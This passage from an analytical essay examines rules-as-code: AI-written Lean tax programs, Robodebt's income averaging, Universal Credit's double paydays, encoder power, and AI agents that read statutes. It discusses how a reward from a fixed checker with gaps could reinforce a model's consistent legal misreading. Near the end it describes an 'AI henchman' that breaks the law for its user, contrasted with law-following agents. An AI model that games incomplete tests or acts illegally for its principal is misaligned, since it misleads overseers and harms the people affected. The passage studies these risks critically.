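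Han and colleagues had AI models translate American tax forms into Lean, a language designed for machine-checked proofs. Their system writes a small function for each calculated box on a form, runs the program on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, and rewrites any function that gives the wrong value. The finished program has more than 10,000 lines. With GPT-6, the system got the right results on all 51 new returns, which accountants had written separately. Models that filled in returns directly, even with web search, got at most 66% right. GPT-6 also reached 100% when it debugged its program in the ordinary way, so the feedback from test returns may matter more than the system's new method of repairing functions. By comparison, the American government's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, though it was a complete filing service.

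The program is written in Lean, but the evidence that it is correct comes from test returns, not from a proof. Han and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a limited set of returns does not establish agreement for every taxpayer. They started from forms and instructions because these need much less interpretation than statutes. But the tax authority's staff had already interpreted the statute when they wrote the forms, and a program that follows a form perfectly will repeat any mistake in it.

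When programs and proofs are easy to produce, the remaining work is to check the specification against the law. Using more AI does not necessarily help, because if one model writes the program, the specification and the proof from the same misreading of the law, they will be consistent with each other and the proof will not reveal the error.

### Verified law as a training signal

Heydari and Leowald want to use a formal checker to train legal AI as well as to check its answers. A language model would write several encodings of the same provision in an extended version of Catala. An encoding would earn full marks if it was well formed and passed tests drawn from legal commentaries and worked examples, partial marks if it was well formed but failed some checks, and nothing if it was malformed. Training would then make the model more likely to produce encodings like those that scored above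 the group's average.

The proposal calls this reward "perfect" because a fixed program awards it, so the model cannot earn marks by sounding persuasive. But the tests can miss errors. If none of the tests for the $90 benefit involves child support, an encoding that wrongly counts child support as income would earn full marks, and training would reinforce the misreading. The proposal sends difficult cases to legal experts, but it selects them by mixed results or high uncertainty, and training discards any group in which every encoding passes. A misreading that the model makes consistently might therefore never reach an expert.

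For terms that call for judgement, the paper claims only to ensure a complete and well-ordered argument, not to solve open texture. For example, when the issue is whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce, a language model answers five questions drawn from *United States v. Lopez* (1995), including whether the activity is economic. The checker ensures that the model has answered all five in order.

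Even these structural checks involve interpretation. The checker also enforces a rule that a regulation of non-economic activity fails regardless of the other factors. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court did not adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. The encoder has therefore put a disputed reading into the part of the system that is supposed to be certain.

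Heydari and Leowald also rely on Horty's theory that precedents leave fewer questions open as cases accumulate, but they describe in a footnote a case in which this failed. A court of appeals treated an earlier ruling as settling that a dredge was not a "vessel", but in 2005 the Supreme Court held that it was. A program that encoded the earlier ruling could have passed every check and still given the wrong answer.

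The paper acknowledges that a formal program may encode the wrong rule, and argues that ordinary language models have the same problem and also invent sources and reason unreliably. That is a fair argument for checking a model's output. But nobody has yet tested the proposed system against others, so the benefits for training remain a prediction. The paper also overstates Catala's record by crediting it with finding a bug in the production software of France's family benefits agency. According to the study it cites, the bug was a missing rule in OpenFisca.

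### When these checks restrain an encoder

Publishing code restrains an encoder only if somebody can read it well enough to object. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 French law students with no programming experience a short introduction to Catala and an encoding of the American home-sale rule with a `<=` sign deliberately reversed. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them had spotted this serious error. The team found this encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students did not know American tax law. Even so, the result shows that a lawyer's certification is not enough without test cases and a programmer's help.

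Readers also need a right to obtain unpublished code, such as part of France's housing benefits program. The right should cover code that a contractor wrote or that runs inside a commercial product, as well as parameters, past versions and official test cases. Government ministries need this right too. According to Merigoux and colleagues, the ministries that supervise France's family benefits agency had no access to its source code and lacked the expertise to inspect or replicate it. The agency chose the improvement targets that the ministries set for it. When it said that it could not implement a rule, the ministry rewrote the rule.

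Finally, some body must be required to answer objections. The French government corrected the wrong amount in its housing order within months, but an obvious misprint is easy to admit. An agency has more reason to resist an objection to its reading of "income", because accepting it may affect thousands of past payments. The body should therefore have to give reasons by a fixed date, and it needs the power to change the code and reopen old decisions. Otherwise, the parent with $50 in child support could point to the exact line that misapplies the statute and still receive $57 a week.

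## Benefit systems whose code departed from the law

An Australian benefit program that became known as Robodebt worked out people's income over the wrong period. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to demand at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis.

When a benefit system departs from the law, a programmer may have made a mistake, the agency may have chosen one reading of a disputed rule, or officials may have adopted a policy that they had reason to know was unlawful. The cause affects which checks will work. Comparing a program with its specification catches programming mistakes, but it would not have caught Robodebt, because the program did what its designers intended.

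### A fortnightly rule and a yearly figure

Australian law sets unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight. As Justice Murphy explained in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the income tests have applied to each fortnight's income since July 2010, so someone with irregular shifts may be entitled to a different amount each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, every fortnight.

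The tax office held totals for much longer periods, usually a year. Robodebt compared the two sets of records in five steps:

1. The program took a person's employment income from the tax office and divided it evenly among the fortnights of the period.
2. It compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the figures differed in a way that suggested an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income.
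4. If the person did not reply, or could not produce enough evidence, it treated the averaged figure as the person's real income.
5. It recalculated the benefit and sent a demand for the difference.

The government could then take the money from tax refunds, bank accounts or later benefits, and also used private debt collectors. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. Some of the letters asked for payslips from jobs that people had left years earlier.

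Step 4 is a rule about missing information, like deciding what to do when an agency does not know whether a claimant is a student. Joel Townsend, director of the law clinics at Monash University, told the lawyers' magazine LSJ that the system in effect made recipients disprove a debt when Centrelink should have had to prove it. A recipient who had lost their payslips could therefore owe money that a recipient with the same earnings and all their payslips did not.

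### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a single person aged 30 without children earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit. The person reports all income correctly. Their income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights.

YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017) gives the rules for late 2017. The full payment was A$538.80 a fortnight. The first A$104 of income had no effect, each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduced it by 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 therefore has this effect:

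```
reduction = 0.50 * (254 - 104) + 0.60 * (1000 - 254)
          = 75.00 + 447.60
          = 522.60
```

| Per fortnight | First half of the year, in work | Second half, on Newstart |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$538.80 |
| Benefit due under the law | None claimed | A$538.80 |
| Benefit due according to the averaged figure | None claimed | A$16.20 |
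| Alleged overpayment | None | A$522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged debt is A$6,793.80 of the A$7,004.40 the person received, but the true debt is zero. The example uses the same rates all year for simplicity. Robodebt also covered tax years back to 2010–11, when the thresholds were lower. Klapdor's *Raising the allowance income free area* describes an earlier test with thresholds of A$62 and A$250, under which the same averaged income would have reduced a fortnight's payment by A$544.

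Deanna Amato, whose test case later ended the scheme, was in almost exactly this position. She told the Royal Commission into Robodebt that she had worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year and then stopped to study. She claimed a student benefit only for the second six months, but the program spread her wages over all twelve months.

Few recipients had the steady income that averaging assumes. An analysis prepared for the Royal Commission, which its author summarised on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy, covered people who had earnings while on benefits or in the same year. Fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart had a stable income over the year. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had fortnights when their income differed from their average by over A$200. Many also spent only part of the year on benefits. About 500,000 people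 joined Newstart during 2015–16 and 325,000 left it.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also be harmless in the example if the tax record gave the dates of the job and the program spread the wages over those dates only. The court's 2021 declarations allow for this, since they apply where the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. According to Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, officials had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information.

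Robodebt letters also went to people who had been overpaid. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action had debts that officials ultimately based on payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, and Justice Murphy thought their claims would probably have failed at trial. The 433,000 people who received unlawful demands are counted separately, and some of them may have owed part of the money on a proper calculation.

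Officials could have tested the design against one requirement, that a person who reports every dollar correctly must never owe a debt. The case of anyone who worked for half a year and then claimed benefits would have shown that the program failed this requirement.

### Legal advice before the launch

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services pointed out that the Act required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy staff advised at the same time that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and might produce the wrong debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account of this advice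 and what happened to it.

In February 2015 Human Services sent the proposal to the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, and warned that it would need new legislation. He agreed on 20 February that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes. By 3 March they had a draft for Cabinet, which stated that no legislation was necessary and that the new approach would "not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The draft did not mention averaging or any legal risk. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio.

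Holmes found that Morrison knew the proposal still involved averaging and that, by not asking why the warning had disappeared, he allowed Cabinet to be misled. She also thought that if he had asked Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, Wilson would have told him that Human Services had apparently given up averaging. The two departments seem to have read the same vague sentence differently. A worked example like the one above would have made it much harder to present the proposal as involving no change, since Cabinet would have seen a person with no income losing almost all of their benefit.

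The February document projected 866,857 cases and about A$1 billion in savings, which depended on automation. Holmes described pressure to find savings passing down through the management of both departments from a minister who had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

### Warnings while it ran

By Christmas 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 letters a week, and newspapers were reporting on families who could not pay and on a young man's suicide. Outsiders still struggled to find out how the program calculated debts. One analyst, whose analysis appears on Austaxpolicy, wrote about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that Centrelink could not possibly be doing it. He could have checked if the department had published the calculation, as France has done for its income tax.

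The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice together with newer advice that supported the scheme. The department said that Human Services had changed its use of averaging since 2014, but Holmes found this to be false. She also found that the newer advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. Accounts of the Ombudsman's conclusion differ. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) says the Ombudsman found in April 2017 that the system was operating consistently with legislation and policy, whereas LSJ reports that the Ombudsman's findings did not deal with legality. The scheme continued, and its defenders cited the inquiry as independent support.

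People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had more success. By 30 May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, roughly one for every 15,000 people who received an unlawful demand. One of them, on 8 March, expressly held the method unlawful. Each decision corrected only one person's debt. The government could have appealed to a court and obtained a ruling that applied to everybody, but it neither appealed nor changed the program, which kept making the same error for everyone who had not appealed. According to Holmes, neither department had a system for reviewing such decisions and raising them with the right people.

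A critical article by Professor Terry Carney and another tribunal decision eventually led Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the firm's draft advice of August 2018 found the averaging system impermissible. Holmes thought the department should at least have consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, immediately. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. The Solicitor-General gave similar advice in September 2019. In November the government accepted in Amato's case that her debt was invalid, and stopped raising debts solely from averaged income.

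### Refunds, settlements and conduct findings

In 2020 the government began refunding the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle the class action, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knows that an act is unlawful and harmful, or is recklessly indifferent to whether it is.

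A second settlement, which Justice Beach approved on 23 June 2026, set aside the first settlement's orders and added up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People whose money the government took can accept a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The administrators expect to pay the last individual claims in July 2028. About 125,000 people are due to benefit, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (September 2026).

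Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. The Commission decided in April 2024 to take no action. Its inspector then found that the Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a new investigation began in April 2025. In March 2026 the Commission reported two findings of serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal.
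- Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The Commission found that the other four, including Morrison and the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they had made during the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court, and the admissible evidence was insufficient.

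### Did officials know?

In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew that the system was unlawful. He thought they should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he preferred to explain what happened as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Justice Beach, who had the Royal Commission's documents, took a harsher view in 2026, saying that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it was certainly clear by 2017. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

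It is easier to show that officials had reason to know Robodebt was unlawful than to show what a particular person knew. Social Services had written legal advice before Cabinet approved the scheme, and the government received the tribunal decisions as a party to each case. That is enough for an agency deciding how to supervise its programs to distinguish Robodebt from an honest coding error, even though the Commission found corrupt conduct by only two of the six people it investigated. Much of the in-house legal work was also compromised. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that lawyers at Social Services were still looking for advice to justify averaging in September 2017.

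Robodebt has little to do with open texture. The income test clearly applied to fortnights, and the government admitted in court that it had no proper basis for debts based on averaging alone. A former government adviser, commenting on the Austaxpolicy article, had assumed that averaging was a programmer's mistake, because anyone who looked at the legislation for 15 minutes would see that the period was a fortnight. Another commenter replied that Australia's Family Tax Benefit does use annual income. Parliament could have chosen a yearly test for Newstart too, but it had not, and the program's designers had no authority to do so themselves.

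Applying the rule still required judgement in borderline cases. If a recipient has lost their payslips but worked regular hours for one employer, an official may reasonably infer a steady wage, though people could disagree about how much evidence this requires. Robodebt removed that judgement by treating a recipient's failure to reply as sufficient evidence.

### Universal Credit and the early payday

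Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, is paid monthly, and each claimant has a monthly assessment period. The program counts the wages that arrive in that period, using figures that employers report electronically. This usually works for someone with a monthly salary, but employers pay early when payday falls on a weekend or a bank holiday.

Suppose a claimant's assessment periods are calendar months, and her salary is due on the first of each month. The first of August 2020 was a Saturday, so her employer would have paid her on Friday 31 July. The program would have counted two salaries in July and none in August, although her monthly salary had not changed.

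To illustrate the cost with invented amounts, suppose her salary is £1,000, her full award is £1,500 a month, the first £300 of monthly earnings does not affect the award, and each further pound reduces it by 60p.

| | July award | August award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One salary counted in each month | £1,080 | £1,080 | £2,160 |
| Both salaries counted in July | £480 | £1,500 | £1,980 |

She loses £180 because she can use the £300 allowance only once. Without an allowance, both totals would be £1,800, but her July award would still fall to £300. A contributor to the advisers' forum rightsnet quoted a June 2020 ministerial statement, which stressed that many affected people lost nothing overall because their award rose the following month. That is true of people without an allowance whose award does not reach zero, but they still have to pay rent in the month their award falls.

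Four claimants challenged the calculation. The High Court decided in their favour on its reading of regulation 54, which governs how the department calculates earned income, and the department appealed. Hall explains in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages* that the Court of Appeal read the regulation differently but still held that the department had acted irrationally by failing to provide another way to calculate these claimants' income (*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, 2020). Irrationality is hard to establish in English law, and showing that a better rule was available is seldom enough.

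The argument involved the department's computer system, and Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* traces the problem to an arbitrary consequence of that system's design. The title quotes Lady Justice Rose, who noted that the department had already refined Universal Credit many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". JUSTICE reports that she added that the department was still piloting the transfer of existing claimants to Universal Credit, and that a pilot is meant to reveal problems before a system goes nationwide. An agency will therefore find it hard to defend an unfair result by saying that its software cannot handle an exception, especially if it has changed the software for other reasons.

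The court left the remedy to the government, which decided not to appeal. Under new rules in force from 16 November 2020, the department can move one of the two salaries to a different assessment period where this produces a more accurate result, according to the charity CPAG's *UC double payment wages new rules*. In June of that year, the department knew of about 1,000 claimants who had disputed their earnings for this reason, and said that others were hard to identify. The number affected was probably higher, since the count included only claimants who had noticed the pattern and complained.

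The *Johnson* ruling did not automatically correct past awards. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the claimant had been given four decisions in 2020, each awarding nothing for a month in which the claimant received two salary payments. The last was dated 28 November, twelve days after the new rules took effect. A lower tribunal upheld all four decisions in August 2021, more than a year after *Johnson*. The Upper Tribunal (2023) set them aside as unlawful and told the department to decide them again.

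*Johnson* is closer to a case of open texture than Robodebt is. Two courts read the same regulation differently, so until June 2020 someone encoding it carefully could have defended either reading. The Court of Appeal, however, thought that the wording did settle the case and that the problem was the result it gave. The ambulance in the park is similar, because the rule plainly applies but following it is foolish. A program that matched regulation 54 perfectly would still have produced unlawful decisions, because the regulation lacked an exception that the law required.

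### Telling the departures apart

The omission of the overseas exemption from OpenFisca was probably a programming error, because no reading of the French statute would have supported leaving it out.

An agency's response to a complaint is often better evidence of the kind of departure than the code itself. Dividing a yearly income by 26 could easily be a programmer's shortcut, and the code would not show that lawyers had warned against it. A programmer who has made a slip can usually correct it without changing anyone's policy. In a dispute over interpretation, the agency can point to the provision it relies on, as the British department did with regulation 54, and ask a court to decide. Robodebt's managers had the tribunal's reasons and avoided a court ruling for years.

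Each departure also calls for a different person to act. A tester can find an omitted exemption, and a court can settle what a regulation means. When a department has received advice that its policy is unlawful, the check has to come from someone whom the people running the policy cannot overrule or mislead. Many of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this problem:

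- Budget proposals should state whether they need new legislation, and departments should attach any legal advice on that question.
- Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they decided not to.
- Senior officials should receive tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues, and the tribunal should publish them.
- Departments should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman.
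- The government should make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

By March 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought these should be enough to prevent the kind of corrupt conduct it had found. These changes would not have helped the claimants in *Johnson*, where nobody concealed anything. A tester could have found the problem there simply by running the rule through a year's calendar, including weekends and bank holidays, and asking why a constant salary produced such uneven awards.

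| Case | Kind of departure | Open texture? | Warning sign | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: design, 2014–15 | Policy that officials had reason to know was unlawful | No | Lawyers advised that the Act required actual fortnightly income | Calculate by hand, from the Act, the benefit of someone who worked for half the year |
| Robodebt: Cabinet approval, 2015 | The same policy, with its method left out of the proposal | No | The warning about new legislation disappeared within two weeks | Attach the legal advice and one worked example to the proposal |
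| Robodebt: operation, 2016–19 | The same policy, continued after rulings against it | No | About 29 tribunal decisions rejected averaging | Send each decision to the heads of both departments and require them to appeal or stop |
| Universal Credit: two paydays in one month, until 2020 | Disputed reading, then a regulation with an irrational effect | Partly, since two courts read the regulation differently | Awards rose and fell although the salary stayed the same | Simulate a full year of paydays for every possible assessment period |
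| OpenFisca: overseas income cap, 2021 | Programming slip | No | None, because the test cases all passed | Read the code beside the statute, one exception at a time |

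## The legal force of code and the power of its authors

Robodebt's programmers probably had little power over the scheme, because officials had already chosen income averaging. Diver's claim that translating law into code gives the translator power therefore needs testing. Some encoders only write down what somebody else has decided, while others make decisions themselves, perhaps without noticing.

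### From the front desk to the design team

In 1980 Michael Lipsky used the name "street-level bureaucrats" for welfare workers, police officers and others who apply rules to the public face to face. He argued that their daily decisions effectively become public policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to such officials' discretion when the Dutch government automated student grants and speeding fines.

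Officials in the grants department once judged each applicant personally. They decided a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and automating one step required standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Under a new Act in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

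Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign was missing. Under the system that followed, cameras recorded the speed and a computer sent out a fixed fine. A missing sign was no longer legal grounds for reducing it.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the system designers, IT experts and legal policy staff who define vague terms and link data between agencies. For example, the designers of the grants system encoded an interpretation of the travel expense rules, and an administrative court rejected that interpretation. The speeding fines are weaker evidence because the legislature itself had replaced individual judgement with fixed amounts, which left the designers less to decide.

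Bovens and Zouridis see this mainly as a problem of political control, because a choice that applies to every student is more like making a rule than deciding a case. They want parliament to check how agencies translate its laws into software, and agencies to put their decision trees online. Hardship clauses would let people raise circumstances that the program ignores.

They also see gains, since a computer cannot penalise a student for arriving by car. Research they cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, so keeping an official involved gives little protection by itself.

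### One phrase in 400,000 claims

Suppose that 500 officials decide 400,000 claims a year, and that 20,000 of those claims, or 40 per official, depend on how the official reads the phrase "living together". 300 officials read it generously and pay, while 200 read it strictly and refuse. The agency then replaces all 500 officials with a program in which one line of code defines the phrase.

| Who reads the phrase | Claims refused because of it | Claims affected if one person changes their mind |
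|---|---|---|
| 500 officials | 8,000 | 40 |
| One encoder, strictly | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| One encoder, generously | 0 | 20,000 |

The encoder's reading affects 500 times as many claims as any one official's. The program can be an improvement because it treats people in similar circumstances alike. The officials paid 12,000 such people and refused 8,000, depending on who opened the file. If a court rejects the strict reading, the agency can change one line of code instead of retraining 200 people.

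But the officials' inconsistency was also useful, because an adviser with two similar clients, one paid and one refused, could see that the phrase was open to argument. If a program refuses everyone in that position, advisers lose that evidence.

### Rules without rulemaking

Before an American agency makes a binding rule, it must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers make such rules without taking any of these steps. Federal law defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Courts also look at what an agency does. In one case, an agency had followed a supposedly non-binding policy statement about 292 times out of 300, and the court treated the statement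 as a rule. A program that applies one interpretation in hundreds of thousands of cases is even more consistent, so Citron thinks it can create a new rule even if nobody intended one.

An agency could argue that its program only interprets existing law, and that interpretative rules are exempt from public comment requirements. Citron answers that when the code is secret, outsiders can hardly tell whether it interprets existing law or makes new rules. That is a good argument for publishing the code, but it does not show that every interpretation written into code is a new rule.

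Her main evidence comes from Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, even though staff reviewed and finalised its results. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, but it was not corrected until March 2007. Meanwhile, staff entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

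The Colorado case shows how far a programmer's mistake can spread. The lack of public comment was less clearly the problem, because inviting comments could not have made those limits lawful. A cancer charity might have spotted the mistake in a published draft, but so might a competent tester. Public comment is better suited to choosing between defensible readings of a term, such as "living together".

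### Four kinds of legal standing

The code's legal standing determines how an encoder's mistake affects someone's rights. In the earlier example, the statute entitles a parent to $72 a week, but the code calculates $57 because it wrongly counts her child support as income.

| Standing of the code | What the parent is entitled to | Who can correct the code |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted as law | $57 if the code replaced the text; if the legislature enacted both, a court has to reconcile them | The legislature |
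| Official, but subordinate to the text | $72 | The office that publishes it, on its own initiative or after a court ruling |
| A reading that citizens may safely rely on | $72, and she may keep any overpayment the code causes | The body that issued it, for future claims |
| A mere tool | $72 | Its owner |

According to the Legislative Drafting Office of Jersey, a small island territory associated with the United Kingdom, a minority of people in the Rules as Code movement want the code itself to be the law, with software generating the English text from it. Most want the human-language version to remain the law, with the code merely explaining it.

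The third arrangement would protect people from the state's mistakes, but the legislature would probably have to create it by statute. Mr Pintarich's experience with the Australian tax office shows how little an official letter may protect someone without such a statute. The arrangement also becomes complicated when a third person loses money. If an employer is protected for relying on official code that understates holiday pay, the legislature has to decide whether the employees can still claim the difference, and from whom.

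Code used merely as a tool has the least formal authority, but it may still determine what a person receives. Diver quotes the legal scholar Andrew Le Sueur's proposal to treat "the app" as the law, because the app regulates the relationship between citizen and state in automated decisions. Le Sueur wants to bring such programs under democratic control, like other legislation. Such control does not require giving them priority over the statute.

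### The New Zealand study

The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) summarises a study by Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes that the Foundation funded. They concluded that Parliament should not enact legislation as code, because this would undermine the separation of powers and the role of judges, and give the executive too much control. The worry about the executive is understandable because government departments would probably employ the people who wrote the code, and few members of parliament could check it.

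The study nonetheless supported coded models of the law that remain subordinate to the written version, as a way to improve public services and access to justice. It recommended using the Better Rules method to redraft the Resource Management Act, so that computers could process as much of each consent application as possible. It also proposed a "sandbox" in which government, universities, companies and civil society groups would openly build models together before anyone put them into service.

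New Zealand statutes already allowed some agencies to make decisions with "automated electronic systems". The study called for more guidance from Parliament on how to judge whether such a system is reasonably reliable, including whether it interprets the law correctly. Without that guidance, engineers could easily call a program reliable because it ran for ten years without crashing, even if it applied the wrong legal definition of "income" every day.

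The study also criticised a bill to introduce a compulsory national internet filter. The bill left government agencies to decide how the filter would work, and nobody had yet written the procedures for review and appeal. An agency could therefore gain a great deal of power through software that Parliament had never enacted as law.

### Keeping the law open to argument

Diver's research project, COHUBICOL, puts more weight on people's ability to dispute what a law means. A written rule has no effect until somebody applies it, which leaves time to object or propose another reading, whereas a program carries out its author's reading at once. Diver concludes that encodings should never have legal effect, though he accepts software that helps drafters check their logic.

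When the law is in code, even a court victory may not put the judge's reading into practice. If a court holds that child support is not income, somebody has to translate that judgment into code, and that person probably works for the executive. A dispute about the translation would produce another judgment to translate. Diver argues that this would leave coders in the executive interpreting the courts.

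Mireille Hildebrandt, who leads the project, gave an example in a 2022 keynote published by COHUBICOL. Article 5 of the GDPR treats reusing personal data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting it. Article 6 lists five criteria for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. Someone encoding the regulation has to decide whether research must also meet these criteria. European data protection authorities seemed to think the criteria were still relevant, but only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. Hildebrandt adds that such gaps can be political compromises, and that the regulation might never have passed if legislators had had to resolve them all.

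Disputing a written law is often difficult too. Diver acknowledges that legal texts can be obscure and expensive to access, and a claimant without a lawyer may gain little from the freedom to dispute them. People can also dispute code if the agency publishes it and a tribunal can overrule it. But the program keeps applying the agency's reading until somebody wins a challenge, which harms people who need the money in the meantime.

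### Manuals and Waddington's added layer

Hildebrandt concedes that agencies already write internal policy rules in private, and that publishing them as code could make them easier to scrutinise. A manual requiring all 500 officials to read "living together" strictly would have nearly the same effect as the line of code, except that officials can depart from a manual, while a program allows exceptions only if its designers have provided for them. Bovens and Zouridis note that Dutch officials must consider in each case whether to apply a policy rule, although in practice such rules constrain them.

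Matthew Waddington, who leads Jersey's work on computer-readable legislation, wants to encode much less of the law than most benefit agencies do. His project marks up the "if", "and", "or" and "not" in a draft law and publishes the markup only as an explanatory aid. He told Soni and Adithya that if a law requires farmers to feed their animals, people may argue about who is a farmer and what counts as an animal. Once they have answered those questions, they can use the logic to work out whether this person must feed that creature. The text remains the starting point, and a court may still depart from its apparent meaning, for example to protect human rights. He worries about coders who replace the text with an approximation and expect a judge to fix the result later.

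In its report *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), Jersey's drafting office describes a free tool that turns a draft provision into an interactive map. A policy officer clicks on each condition to mark it met or not met, and the map shows whether the legal effect follows. Testing cases this way could have revealed the student carer problem before the provision was passed, when the legislature could still have chosen the answer itself. The project lost its dedicated funding in mid-2025 and continues with the help of volunteers.

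The Jersey office also explains how others could add to its layer. For a law on how banks vet their customers, the drafters would publish the law's logical structure, then the government department would add its reading, the regulator its guidance, and each bank its own business rules. Every addition rests on further assumptions that a court might reject, but keeping the layers separate would show who made which choice.

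Waddington's approach gives the encoder little room to change the law, but it leaves out much that affects a person's rights, including case law and general defences such as duress. Someone else has to settle those points before an agency can pay a claim, so much of the power that worries Citron and Diver would lie in the later layers. The project also concentrates on new legislation, whereas many benefit systems apply decades-old statutes.

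### When encoding becomes power

An encoder has the most power when the rule is unsettled and the program applies it to many people, can be reviewed by few outsiders, and is expensive to change. The programmer whose date library handles 29 February birthdays is applying an unsettled rule, but the choice affects only a few pensioners, by one day's money each. The Dutch designers' reading of travel expenses probably affected far more people, but a court was able to reject it.

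Colorado's law on cancer patients was settled, yet the wrong rule stayed in the system for nearly two years after the newspaper report. Critics could at least point to the statute. If the statute had been unclear, the agency could have defended the programmers' choice as a reasonable interpretation, and the patients would have needed a court to reject it.

Secrecy makes such a challenge harder. Texas refused a request for the data model of its benefits system, and in 2004 the state's attorney general agreed that releasing it would reveal confidential client information. Citron replies that the part of the code containing the rules held no client information.

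The cost of changing software can also influence laws before they are written. Citron reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. People who might have qualified under those policies had no decision to appeal and no code to inspect.

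## AI agents that read the law directly

If an agency gives an AI agent the statute itself, nobody has to translate it into code. A language model can read "without good cause", look up how tribunals have used the phrase and consider a claimant's own account of a missed appointment. But whoever builds and sets up the agent still makes many of the choices an encoder would make, and some of them are harder to find afterwards than a line of code.

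### Refusing illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose an AI agent that would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to a lawful end, such as hacking into a rival's computer when its user has asked only for the rival's prices. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever this helps the person it works for and it expects to get away with it. They care most about the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and tort law (on compensation for harm). They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to letting an agent take some actions that may turn out to be illegal.

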